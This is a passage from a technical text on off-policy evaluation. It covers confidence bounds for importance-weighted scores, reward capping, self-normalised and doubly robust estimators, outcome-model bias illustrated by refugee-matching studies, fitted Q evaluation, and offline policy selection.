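This margin allows for the worst case, in which half the weighted rewards are 0 and half are $b$. Weighted rewards usually vary much less than that. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Thomas and colleagues take from Maurer and Pontil (2009), uses the observed variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the weighted rewards:

$$V\;\ge\;\hat V-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

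The largest possible weighted reward $b$ still appears, but the bound divides it by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so its effect fades faster.

For example, suppose one round in twenty has weight 20 and the rest have weight 0. Rewards are 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.5, so $b$ is 20 and the variance of the weighted rewards is 9.75. The table gives the margins at 95% confidence. Its last column assumes the score is normally distributed, which is only approximately true.

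| Rounds | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.59 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.245 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 rounds and a score of 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.26 and the empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.40. With 100 rounds, the term containing $b$ is so large that the empirical Bernstein bound is worse than Hoeffding's.

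The approximation has the smallest margin because it doesn't account for what may be missing from the log. The bootstrap, another approximate method, draws many new logs at random from the recorded rounds and measures how much the score varies between them. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues for such methods in fields like robotics, where exact bounds can require more data than is available. But if the help site applied the bootstrap to its perfect record, every new log would also be perfect, and the lower bound would be 1 for a policy worth −9.

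### Capping large weighted rewards

Even the empirical Bernstein bound is useless if $b$ is enormous. Suppose the site showed B with probability 0.5 to 99% of its visitors, and with probability 0.0001 to the other 1%. B helps half the visitors in each group, so "always B" is worth 0.50. A visitor from the small group who is shown B and is satisfied has a weighted reward of 10,000. A log of 10,000 rounds will almost certainly contain no such visitor, so the score will be around 0.495, but the empirical Bernstein bound will be about −8.1 because $b$ is 10,000.

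Thomas and colleagues avoid this by capping the weighted rewards. They choose a cap $c$ and replace each $X_i$ with $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. Capping can only lower the expected score, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[X_i]=V(\pi),$$

and any lower bound on the expected capped score is also a lower bound on the policy's value. Since the $Y_i$ lie between 0 and $c$, the site can apply the empirical Bernstein bound with $c$ in place of $b$. With a cap of 2, the expected score falls by only 0.005, and the lower bound on a typical log rises from −8.1 to 0.47.

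This works even if the site never showed B to the small group. The missing rewards can only lower the expected score, as they did for article C. So if rewards are never negative, the lower bound doesn't require overlap, although it becomes looser as more of the policy's actions are missing.

Capping helps because the score's errors are lopsided. In the example, the score can be at most 0.5 too low, since it can't fall below zero, but in about one log in 200, a satisfied visitor from the small group raises it by 1. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) uses the same asymmetry to learn policies from logs, and advises against inequalities that treat overestimates and underestimates alike when rewards are positive. The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues also need no limit on the weights, because a gambler who bets on high rewards can lose only a limited amount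 per round.

If the cap is too low, it discards too much reward, and if it is too high, the problem of a large range returns. The site has to choose the cap without looking at the rounds it uses for the bound. If it tried many caps on the same rounds and kept the highest bound, chance errors in those rounds would influence its choice. Thomas and colleagues set aside one twentieth of the data, use it to predict which cap will give the highest bound, and compute the bound from the rest. Bottou and colleagues had earlier used the fifth-largest weight in the log as a threshold and discarded the rounds above it. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this method gives only an approximate guarantee, because the threshold depends on the same data.

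### When rewards can be negative

Now suppose that B doesn't help the small group and instead loses the site 50 each time it is used there. The value of "always B" falls to 0.495 − 0.50 = −0.005. If the site caps the weights at 2, a loss in this group counts as 100 instead of 500,000. The expected capped score is then 0.4949, far above the policy's value, so a lower bound on the capped score is not a safe lower bound on that value.

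Capping the weighted rewards instead of the weights doesn't help either. An upper cap still lowers the expected score, but it leaves the loss of 500,000 in place, so the range and the margin stay enormous.

If the site knows that no reward is below −50, it can add 50 to every reward, compute a capped bound, and subtract 50 from the result. The shifted rewards are never negative, so the bound is safe again. But the visitors in the large group now have rewards of 50 or 51 instead of 0 or 1, and their weight is still 0 or 2. The weighted rewards vary about 60 times as much as before, mainly because how often the site showed B varies by chance. With 10,000 rounds and a cap of 102, the margin is 1.46 instead of 0.025.

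Shifting also changes the penalty for a missing action. Zero now stands for the worst possible reward, so each part of the policy that the log doesn't cover counts as a loss of 50. This penalty is necessary for a guarantee that holds even if the missing actions are as harmful as the limit allows.

### Long sequences of decisions

The largest possible weighted reward grows rapidly with the number of steps because the steps' weights are multiplied together. In the example of doctors who toss a coin at each step, a matching sequence has a weight of 1,024 after ten steps and 1,048,576 after twenty. With total rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 160 trillion recorded twenty-step sequences for a margin of 0.1. A judged policy that stays closer to the logging policy is easier to assess. If no step has a weight above 1.2, the weight after twenty steps is at most about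 38.

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues tested their bound on a standard simulated task in which a weak car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Each of the 100,000 recorded attempts had up to 20 decisions, and each attempt's total reward lay between 0 and 1. The largest weighted reward in the data was about 316, although the largest possible was over a billion. The importance-weighted average was 0.191.

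| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Capped weighted rewards | 0.154 |

Anderson's 1969 bound also does not depend on the largest possible value. It counts a small share of the highest observed values as zero, about 0.4% with 100,000 attempts. The bound works reasonably well when a few values are extremely large but tends to be loose otherwise. It also requires all the data to come from a single logging policy.

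Thomas and colleagues also tested a policy for choosing advertisements, using a simulator trained on records from a large company's website. Over 20 decisions, the old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. The capped bound for the new policy was 0.077 with records of two million visitors, just above the old policy's value, and 0.0803 with five million, while the Hoeffding bound never rose above −22.

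In his dissertation later that year, Thomas simulated a different company's website with ten decisions per visitor. He also improved the weighting so that each click's weight depended only on the decisions made up to that point. With 100,000 visitors, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 4.47 clicks per thousand visits, above the old policy's rate of 4.32. The new policy's rate was 4.96. These results show that safe bounds can be tight enough to justify a new policy even when clicks are rare, but both tests used simulators whose visitors did not change over time.

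Thomas's dissertation also shows how an unbiased score can be far too low in practice. In a small grid world, the judged policy followed one path half the time. The logging policy followed it with probability $1.4\times10^{-47}$, so its importance weight was about $3.6\times10^{46}$. About half of the score's expected value came from this path, which never appeared in millions of recorded attempts. Total rewards were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing path lowered the score. With negative rewards, a missing path could just as easily have hidden large losses and made the score too high.

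### Dividing by the total weight

Another way to control large weights is to divide by their sum instead of the number of rounds:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_ir_i}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

This self-normalised score is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. It usually varies less than the ordinary importance-weighted average, but it is biased.

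When the log has one round, the weight cancels and the self-normalised score is that round's reward, whose mean is the logging policy's value. On the original help site, the logging policy shows B with probability 0.2 and has a value of 0.52. Suppose the judged policy shows B with probability 0.9 and so has a value of 0.59. Its score averages 0.52 with one round, 0.535 with two and 0.579 with ten, and approaches 0.59 as the log grows.

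Here the score starts too low because the logging policy is worse than the judged one, but it would start too high if the logging policy were better. In one of Thomas's grid-world tests, the logging policy had a value of about 0.97 and the judged policy about 0.90. When the log was short, bootstrap bounds based on self-normalised scores were on average above the judged policy's value. Thomas considers this tolerable if the bounds are used only to decide whether to replace the logging policy, since they were still generally below the logging policy's value. But they are not reliable for estimating the judged policy's value.

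Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower bound that accounts for the bias. With probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, for any $x\ge2$,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;B\,\big(\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi)-\varepsilon\big)-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},$$

where any negative result becomes 0, as does the bracket if it is negative. The last term covers chance variation in the contexts. The factor $B$ is at most 1 and corrects for the bias. To calculate it, the analyst keeps the recorded contexts, repeatedly draws new actions from the logging policy, and averages $n$ divided by the total weight without the heaviest round. $B$ is one over that average, or 1 if that is smaller.

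The margin $\varepsilon$ depends on how much a single round can change the score:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{2(U+\bar U)\Big(x+\tfrac12\ln\big(1+U/\bar U\big)\Big)} .$$

To compute $U$, the analyst takes each round's share of the total weight, adds the share the round would have if the logging policy chose its action again, and squares the sum. $U$ is the total of these squares over all rounds, averaged over simulated actions. $\bar U$ is the average of $U$ over new logs with the same contexts. These calculations require no cap or limit on the weights, but the analyst must know the logging policy's probabilities for every action.

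The bound also requires a strong assumption, that in every context exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This fits a program that sorts pictures into categories, where only one label is correct, but not the help site, where both articles or neither might solve a visitor's problem. The original proof did not make this assumption, but Kuzborskij and colleagues later found a mistake in its treatment of the bias. They added the assumption to repair the proof, and say that it remains open whether the original step is true.

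*Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019) gives an earlier bound for rewards between 0 and 1, but only for policies that ignore the context. According to Kuzborskij and colleagues, the newer bound is much tighter.

They tested their bound on simulated classification problems. In one test with 10,000 rounds and an effective sample size of 655, the bound never exceeded the true value in 100 repetitions. Three competing bounds never exceeded it either, but they were considerably looser at high confidence levels. A fifth method, which is exact only for infinitely large logs, came much closer to the true value but exceeded it too often. On two real datasets with about 6,000 records each, every finite-sample bound was useless at 99% confidence, so they used 95%.

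The self-normalised bound isn't always tighter than the simpler ones. In the earlier example with weights of 0 or 20, and assuming that each context has one correct action, its margin at 10,000 rounds would be about 0.27, compared with 0.102 for the empirical Bernstein bound. Even if the judged policy is the logging policy, so all weights are 1, its margin is about 0.09, compared with 0.012 for Hoeffding's bound. The advantage of the self-normalised bound is that it still works when the largest possible weight is huge or unknown.

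### When rewards change over time

All these bounds apply to the period in which the site collected its log and don't cover the policy's value afterward. If the rounds are independent, the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds cover the policy's average value over that period, even if the value changed during it.

Thomas's bounds assume that the environment stays the same. He says this is often false and considers it the bounds' main drawback. With thousands of recorded sequences, he says, treating the average as normally distributed may be a minor error by comparison. A company that insists on an exact bound for last year's value may therefore be avoiding a smaller error than the one it risks by assuming that the environment hasn't changed since.

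The site could assume a limit on how fast the policy's value falls, such as 0.01 per month. Suppose it has a lower bound of 0.47 for the policy's average value over the past twelve months. Each month of the coming year is twelve months after the corresponding month of the past year, so next year's average is at least 0.47 − 0.12 = 0.35.

Alternatively, the site could assume that a trend will continue. If the policy's estimated values in the last four quarters were 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51, extending the straight line gives 0.48 for the next quarter, below the past year's average of 0.555. In 2020, Yash Chandak and colleagues developed methods that use importance weights to estimate what a policy would have earned at each point in the past, then extrapolate from those estimates. The resulting intervals depend on the assumed form of the trend as well as on sampling error, and a sudden change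 would make them unreliable.

A distributionally robust bound makes no forecast. It allows for any change up to a certain size and reports the worst case. Nian Si, Fan Zhang, Zhengyuan Zhou and Jose Blanchet applied this idea to logged decisions in 2020, measuring the size of a change by KL divergence. Let $P$ be the distribution of contexts and rewards behind the log, and let $Q$ be a future distribution whose divergence from $P$ is at most $\rho$. The policy's lowest possible value is then

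$$\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)\le\rho}V_Q(\pi)=\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-r(\pi)/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\rho\Big\},$$

where $r(\pi)$ is the reward under the policy's action. The right-hand side involves only the old distribution, so the site can estimate it from the log by weighting each $e^{-r_i/\alpha}$ with its importance weight.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the worst case is the lowest success rate $q$ for which

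$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le\rho,$$

where $p$ is the old success rate. Suppose "always B" was worth 0.60.

| Allowed divergence $\rho$ | Lowest future value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 |

In the earlier version of the site, B helps 90% of visitors on computers and 30% of those on phones. If the share of phone users rises from 50% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.02 and the value of "always B" falls to 0.54. The robust bound is lower, at 0.50, because the same allowance also covers other changes, such as an update that makes B less useful to everyone.

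The lower bound must also account for sampling error. If the site has only a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.47 on the old value, it can substitute 0.47 for $p$. With an allowance of 0.02, the lower bound for the future value is then 0.37.

The site can't determine from the log how large an allowance it needs. It can measure how much its visitors changed between earlier years, but next year's change may be larger. A finite allowance also excludes any outcome that was impossible before, because such an outcome makes the divergence infinite. If a software update next year causes article B to start wiping hard drives, no finite $\rho$ covers that change.

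## When can a model's predicted outcomes stand in for missing ones?

Importance weighting gives wide margins of error when a policy often takes actions that are rare in the log. An outcome model still gives a precise-looking number, because it predicts a reward for every action, and many researchers report that number as the policy's value. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise decisions, and claimed a gain in their abstracts. Of the 55 papers, 53 estimated the gain with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decisions. Only nine reported a confidence interval, and none of these intervals accounted for the search for the best decisions. These shares may differ elsewhere, because the sample covers one journal and a language model did the first screening.

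Many of the 53 papers gave no justification. Among the rest, 25 cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability, meaning that refitting it on resampled data gave similar results. Four papers fitted a separate model on separate data to judge the decisions. Bastani and colleagues argue that none of this makes the estimate trustworthy, even if the log comes from a randomised trial.

### The error that splitting leaves behind

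Let $d(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]$ be the amount by which the outcome model overrates action $a$ in context $x$. Suppose the analyst learns the policy on one part of the data, fits the outcome model on another and scores the policy on a third. For that policy and that model, the average error of the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\mathrm{OM}}(\pi)\big]-V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,d(x,a).$$

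If $d$ came only from chance errors in the data used to fit the model, it would average zero over many such datasets, and using separate data would solve the problem. But a model with the wrong functional form makes nearly the same errors whichever part of the data it is fitted to, so a policy that follows one model's highest predictions picks actions that the other model overrates too. A search for high predictions tends to find policies for which this persistent bias is large and positive.

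Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment whose strength $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward rises in a straight line from 0 at $t=0$ to 1 at $t=0.9$, then drops to 0 at $t=1$. The log is unlimited and has no noise, and the past strengths are uniformly random. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, $\hat r(t)=\beta t$. Least squares gives

$$\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,r]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}=\frac{1.9/6}{1/3}=0.95 .$$

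The model therefore recommends $t=1$, where it predicts a reward of 0.95 but the actual reward is 0. The line's mean squared error on the log is only $(1-0.95^2)/3\approx0.03$. Splitting the data makes no difference, because fitting either half of an unlimited log gives the same line.

An error of 0.03 is not especially small here, since the variance of the rewards is only 0.083. An analyst could also notice the problem by checking the tenth of the log with the highest predictions, where predictions average 0.90 and rewards average 0.50. But these checks get weaker as the peak moves to the right. With the peak at 0.99, the mean squared error is 0.003, and in the same tenth of the log, predictions average 0.95 and rewards average 0.91. The recommended treatment still yields 0, while the model predicts 0.995. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sharp drop is unlikely in practice, but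 they argue that problems with many recorded traits have many more places where such errors can occur.

Their other example uses a model of the right shape. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to city B and a few to city A. Each has one recorded trait $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is $bx$ plus noise in both cities, with $b>0$. It therefore makes no difference who goes where. The analyst fits

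$$\hat r=\beta_1t+\beta_2x+\beta_3tx,$$

where $t$ is 1 for city B and 0 for city A. The true coefficients are $\beta_2=b$ and $\beta_1=\beta_3=0$. But $t$ is 1 for almost everyone, so $x$ and $tx$ are almost identical in the log, which determines little more than the sum $\beta_2+\beta_3=b$.

Ridge regression keeps such estimates stable by adding a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the average squared error. This penalty is smallest when $b$ is divided equally, so both coefficients come out near $b/2$. The model then predicts $bx$ in city B and $bx/2$ in city A. When $x$ is negative, $bx/2$ is higher, so the policy chooses city A. The predicted average outcome is $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})\approx0.20b$, although the true average is 0 under every policy. Another ridge regression on fresh data would divide $b$ in the same way and appear to confirm the gain.

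More records from city A reduce the error. If a share $q$ of past refugees went there, $\beta_3$ comes out at about $\lambda b/(q+2\lambda)$, and the false gain is about 0.4 times that. With $\lambda=0.05$, the false gain is about $0.18b$ if 1% of refugees went to A and $0.07b$ if 20% did. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the bias of a correctly shaped model disappears with enough data. In their proof, the bias persists because A's share of the refugees shrinks as the log grows.

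### Why accuracy on the log is not enough

How large this bias can be depends on the model's accuracy and on how much the policy differs from the logging policy. With overlap, and with $w$ as the importance weight, an average over the policy's actions equals a weighted average over logged actions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,d(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\log}[w\,d]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\log}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\log}[d^2]} .$$

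The overestimation is therefore at most the root mean square of the weights times the model's root mean square error on logged data.

Suppose the logging policy chose among 20 actions with equal probability, and the judged policy picks one action in each context. The weight is 20 in one round out of 20 and 0 in the others, so its root mean square is $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. A model with a typical error of 0.05 on the log could then overestimate the policy's value by up to $\sqrt{20}\times0.05\approx0.224$. This happens if the model is exactly right about 19 actions in each context and overrates the one the policy picks by 0.224. If the model's errors average zero over the log, the limit falls only to $\sqrt{19}\times0.05\approx0.218$.

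The bound describes the worst case, which requires errors that every model of the same kind shares. If the 20 actions were equally good and the model's errors were independent and normal, the policy would pick the action with the largest error, and the overestimation would be about 0.09. Using a separate model with independent errors would remove even this overestimation.

The model's error $d$ is also hard to measure, because the log contains individual rewards, not their averages. For yes-or-no rewards with a mean of 0.5, even a perfect model has a root mean square error of 0.500 against the recorded rewards. A model that is typically off by 0.05 has a root mean square error of 0.502. An analyst would need a very long log to tell the two models apart, yet an error of 0.05 alone can make the policy's value uncertain by 0.22.

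In the example with the peak, the policy always chooses one exact strength out of infinitely many. Its weight has no upper limit, so the bound does not limit how large the overestimate can be.

### Correcting the model with recorded rewards

Where the log contains the policy's actions, an analyst can use the recorded rewards to correct the model's estimate. Doubly robust estimation, the method from Li's experiments, does this by adding the average weighted residual (the recorded reward minus the prediction) to the model's average prediction.

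The old outcome model on the help site predicts 0.9 for article B, but B's true average outcome is 0.6. The site shows B in 20% of rounds, each with a weight of 5, and the residual in those rounds averages −0.3. The correction therefore averages 0.2 × 5 × (−0.3) = −0.3 over all rounds, and the estimate for "always B" averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

To see when this works, suppose the analyst uses propensities $\hat\mu$ and the true ones are $\mu$. The model's predictions contribute an error of $\pi d$ for each action. The correction subtracts $\pi d$ times $\mu/\hat\mu$, because the action occurs with probability $\mu$ but the weight divides by $\hat\mu$. What remains is

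$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)\big]-V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,d(x,a)\left(1-\frac{\mu(a\mid x)}{\hat\mu(a\mid x)}\right).$$

If the propensities are right, the last bracket is zero for every action, so even a bad model causes no bias. If the model is right, $d$ is zero, so wrong propensities cause no bias either. The method is called doubly robust because either condition is enough. Both cases require that there are no hidden causes and that the policy and the model were learned from data other than the test rounds.

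When the outcome model and the propensities are both slightly wrong, their errors multiply. If the site had recorded B's propensity as 0.22 instead of the true 0.20, the doubly robust estimate with the old model would be too high by 0.3 × (1 − 0.20/0.22) ≈ 0.03, while importance weighting alone would be too low by about 0.05. But if the recorded propensity were 0.10, the doubly robust estimate would average 0.3, as far from the true value as the uncorrected model's estimate.

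A model also reduces the error due to chance. For "always B" on ten rounds, the standard error is 0.51 with importance weighting alone, 0.39 with the old outcome model and 0.35 with a model that correctly predicts 0.6. It can't fall much further, because even a correct probability leaves each visitor's answer uncertain, and the estimator multiplies that uncertainty by the weights.

### Refugee matching

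In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed using an algorithm to assign refugees to cities. The algorithm predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, then fills the available places to maximize total predicted employment. That study and a later one by Narges Ahani and colleagues estimated that this kind of assignment would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Each study used the same model to assign refugees and to estimate the benefit.

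Bastani and colleagues tested this method in a simulation where no assignment could help. They generated refugees and 43 locations to resemble the American data from the 2018 study. Each refugee's probability of finding work was the average of a personal score and a location score. Since every place gets filled, each set of scores has the same total under any assignment, and so the expected number of refugees who find work is also the same. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and assigned 1,000 others, repeating the assignment 250 times.

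The kind of model used in the 2018 study, an ensemble of small decision trees, produced estimated improvements of around 60% when there were none. Two other kinds of model also produced false gains, though smaller ones. Judging the assignments with models refitted on resampled data removed most of the bias for one kind of model, reduced it for another, and did not help the third. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, because the order changed in other versions of the simulation.

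Importance weighting had no such bias, but its results varied too much to be useful. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would by chance have gone where the algorithm would have sent them. With an employment rate of 34%, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues consider it common to have enough data to fit a model that looks accurate, but too little to check its estimate of a policy's value.

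The simulation shows that the method can estimate a large gain when there is none. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the real assignments were ineffective. After receiving the criticism ahead of its publication, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the American data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, using the placements that a resettlement agency had actually made. They argue that these placements were close to random because the agency did not consider where refugees were likely to find work.

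The analysis used the original predictions and assignments from 2018, and a newer model applied to all of the agency's 2016 placements. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points when the algorithm assigns everyone at once and the propensities are the locations' actual shares. The observed employment rate was about 34% in both datasets.

| Method | 2018 study (95% interval) | Newer model (95% interval) |
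|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Doubly robust, by location | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The importance-weighted version divides by the total weight. The method in the last row replaces each location's propensity with the share of people the algorithm would send there who actually went there. Bansak and colleagues also tried estimated propensities, merged small locations, and assigned refugees one at a time as they arrived. Across all ten versions, the 30 estimates that used recorded outcomes ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of their intervals extended below zero and a seventh started at 0.0.

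These results make a gain of zero less plausible, and the models' own estimates were not consistently higher than the others. But the 30 estimates share much of the same data, so they are not independent confirmations. The intervals are too wide to support Bansak and colleagues' conclusion that the winner's curse, their term for this kind of overestimation, did not drive the 2018 results. According to the doubly robust interval in the first column, the model's estimate of 13.2 points could be almost 18 points too high or 10 points too low. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from who went where in the past, not how the algorithm would perform for future refugees.

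The two groups disagree about how shrinking a model's estimates to keep them stable affects the predicted gain. Bansak and colleagues suggest that shrinkage made their models understate the differences between locations, so the true gain could be larger than predicted. In the ridge example, shrinkage instead created a difference between two equally good cities. This can happen when the model divides one effect among several related traits, and the policy can then exploit the false difference. Both errors are possible, and nobody can tell in advance which will be larger in a model with thousands of small trees.

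A randomised trial avoids this question by measuring what happens when people use the algorithm. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report one in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. It covered about 2,000 refugee cases, each a single person or a family, in Switzerland between 2020 and 2023. Placement officers saw the algorithm's recommended canton for a random half of the cases and a canton drawn at random under the same quotas for the rest. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had produced each recommendation.

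Over three years, the algorithm increased the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3%. The researchers had developed the algorithm themselves, but the outcomes came from government records.

In 2018, the model predicted that a similar algorithm would raise employment in Switzerland from 15% to 26% by the end of the third year, a gain of 11 points. The trial's closest measure, individual employment in the 36th month, rose by 4.6 points from 44.8%. This was less than half the predicted gain, but the two figures describe different policies. Unlike the 2018 calculation, which assigned a whole year's arrivals at once, the trial assigned people as they arrived, had quotas for each nationality and used fewer traits.

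For the policy in the trial, the model's predictions were sometimes much closer. Among people placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months worked, and the trial found a gain of 3.9. The model also predicted a gain for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but the trial found none distinguishable from chance. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, which had changed the economy since the algorithm's training data were collected. They had warned of this problem before receiving the employment data, but had not planned the comparison between years in advance.

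### Sequences of decisions

Fitted Q evaluation extends the outcome model to sequences of decisions. It estimates $Q_h(s,a)$, the total reward from step $h$ onward if someone takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows the judged policy. The program starts at the last step, $H$, and fits a model of the final reward. It then works backward. At each step, it fits a function from some chosen set to the targets

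$$r_i+\hat Q_{h+1}\big(s'_i,\pi(s'_i)\big),$$

where $s'_i$ is the next situation in record $i$. The prediction for the policy's first action is the estimate of its value.

Fitted Q evaluation can use records that importance weighting discards. In the earlier example of doctors who toss a coin at each of ten steps, importance weighting can use only about one patient in 1,024. With fitted Q evaluation, a patient who received the policy's treatment only at step three still provides information about that step. As with the weighting of situations, this works only if the recorded situation contains everything relevant about the past.

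The bound on the outcome model's error carries over. Let $w_h$ be the frequency with which the judged policy reaches a situation and takes an action at step $h$, divided by the frequency in the log. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the root mean square difference, on logged data, between the fitted function and the true average of its target. The errors at successive steps add up, so

$$\big|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\log}[w_h^2]}\;\varepsilon_h .$$

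Suppose patients under the judged policy encounter each situation as often as the recorded patients did. Each $w_h$ is then 0 or 2, with a root mean square of 1.4. If each fit has an error of 0.01, the total error after ten steps is at most 0.14. The weights of whole sequences have a root mean square of 32.

For the total error to be small, the log must therefore include the situations and actions that the policy leads to, not just the policy's actions in situations that used to occur. The set of functions must also contain a good fit to the targets at every step. Containing the true $Q_h$ isn't enough, because the targets are computed from the estimate $\hat Q_{h+1}$, which may be wrong. The usual assumption, called completeness, is that the set contains the average target for every function in the set that the program could use for the next step.

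Without these conditions, small errors can grow exponentially. Suppose every reward is zero, and a program is built to value type 2 situations at twice as much as type 1 situations, which is correct because both are worth zero. The log contains only decisions made in type 1 situations, and each decision leads to a type 2 situation. If the program estimates a value of 0.01 for type 1 at the last step, it assigns 0.02 to type 2, and that becomes its estimate for type 1 one step earlier. The estimate doubles with each step back, so ten steps back it is 10.24 instead of 0.

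Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved in 2020 that estimating a policy's value from logged data can require a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of steps, whatever algorithm is used. This holds even when every policy's true values are a linear function of known features and the log contains plenty of variation in all of those features.

### Choosing a policy without knowing its value

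Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that choosing the best policy is as hard as estimating a policy's value in the worst case, even though choosing may not require an accurate value for each candidate. They show how to use any reliable selection method to estimate a policy's value.

Suppose a policy's value lies between 0 and 1. The analyst adds an initial choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and following the policy, and uses the selection method to choose between them. If the method picks the policy, the analyst raises the guaranteed reward to 0.75, and otherwise lowers it to 0.25. Each repetition halves the range of possible values, so seven repetitions narrow the value to within 0.01, plus the selection method's own tolerance. This requires no new records of the policy, because the analyst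 already knows the guaranteed reward. Therefore, if the selection method needed few records, the analyst could use it to evaluate the policy with few records too.

Liu and colleagues show that with $A$ actions, $H$ steps and enough possible situations, selecting a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can require on the order of $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ recorded sequences, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two actions, 21 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 100 million sequences. Roughly, this is because a reward may depend on one particular series of 20 actions, which random choices produce only about once in a million sequences. Some problems can be much easier. For example, if all candidate policies have the same value, any choice is correct, even if nobody can estimate that value.

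Another selection method uses the Bellman error, which measures a value function's consistency with itself by comparing its value for an action with the average reward plus its highest value in the next situation. This error can be estimated with an ordinary regression, whose settings can be chosen on held-out data. But a function's Bellman error does not always reflect the quality of its policy. For example, the best possible value function multiplied by 100 would have a large error but still recommend the best actions. The method's guarantee therefore requires at least one candidate function to be nearly correct. The log must also include the actions of an optimal policy, not just those of the candidates.

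Liu and colleagues compared both methods in simulations. They also combined them, using fitted Q evaluation to shortlist ten policies and the Bellman error to pick one. The combination worked consistently well on simple control tasks where they made sure the log contained the necessary actions.

The results were much worse on two Atari games, using logs from a widely used benchmark. The researchers trained 90 policies for each game and scored them with fitted Q evaluation on five datasets. The scores had a rank correlation with actual performance of 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout. This correlation is the share of pairs of policies in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, the scores therefore ordered about 56% of pairs correctly for Seaquest and 51% for Breakout, where guessing would give 50%. Neither method nor their combination consistently selected better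 policies than random choice. Two games are too few to show how common such failures are, but nobody had designed these logs to be difficult.

### Choosing the estimator

Analysts must also choose an estimator and set its options, such as the cap on weighted rewards or the type of outcome model. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) adapt cross-validation to make these choices for single decisions. They split the log at random many times. Each time, they apply a candidate estimator to one part and an estimator that is right on average, such as importance weighting, to the other. They select the candidate with the smallest average squared difference between the two estimates and apply it to the whole log.

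Suppose the help site's log has 1,000 rounds and is split in half. An importance-weighted score for "always B" on 500 rounds has a standard error of 0.073. The old outcome model always predicts 0.9, which is off by 0.3, so its expected squared difference from the score on the held-out half is $0.3^2+0.073^2\approx0.095$. The expected squared difference between the importance-weighted scores on the two halves is $0.073^2+0.073^2\approx0.011$. Cross-validation would therefore usually reject the old model. Cief and colleagues recommend dividing the log in proportion to the two estimators' variances, and report that their method was more accurate than earlier ones on nine real-world datasets.

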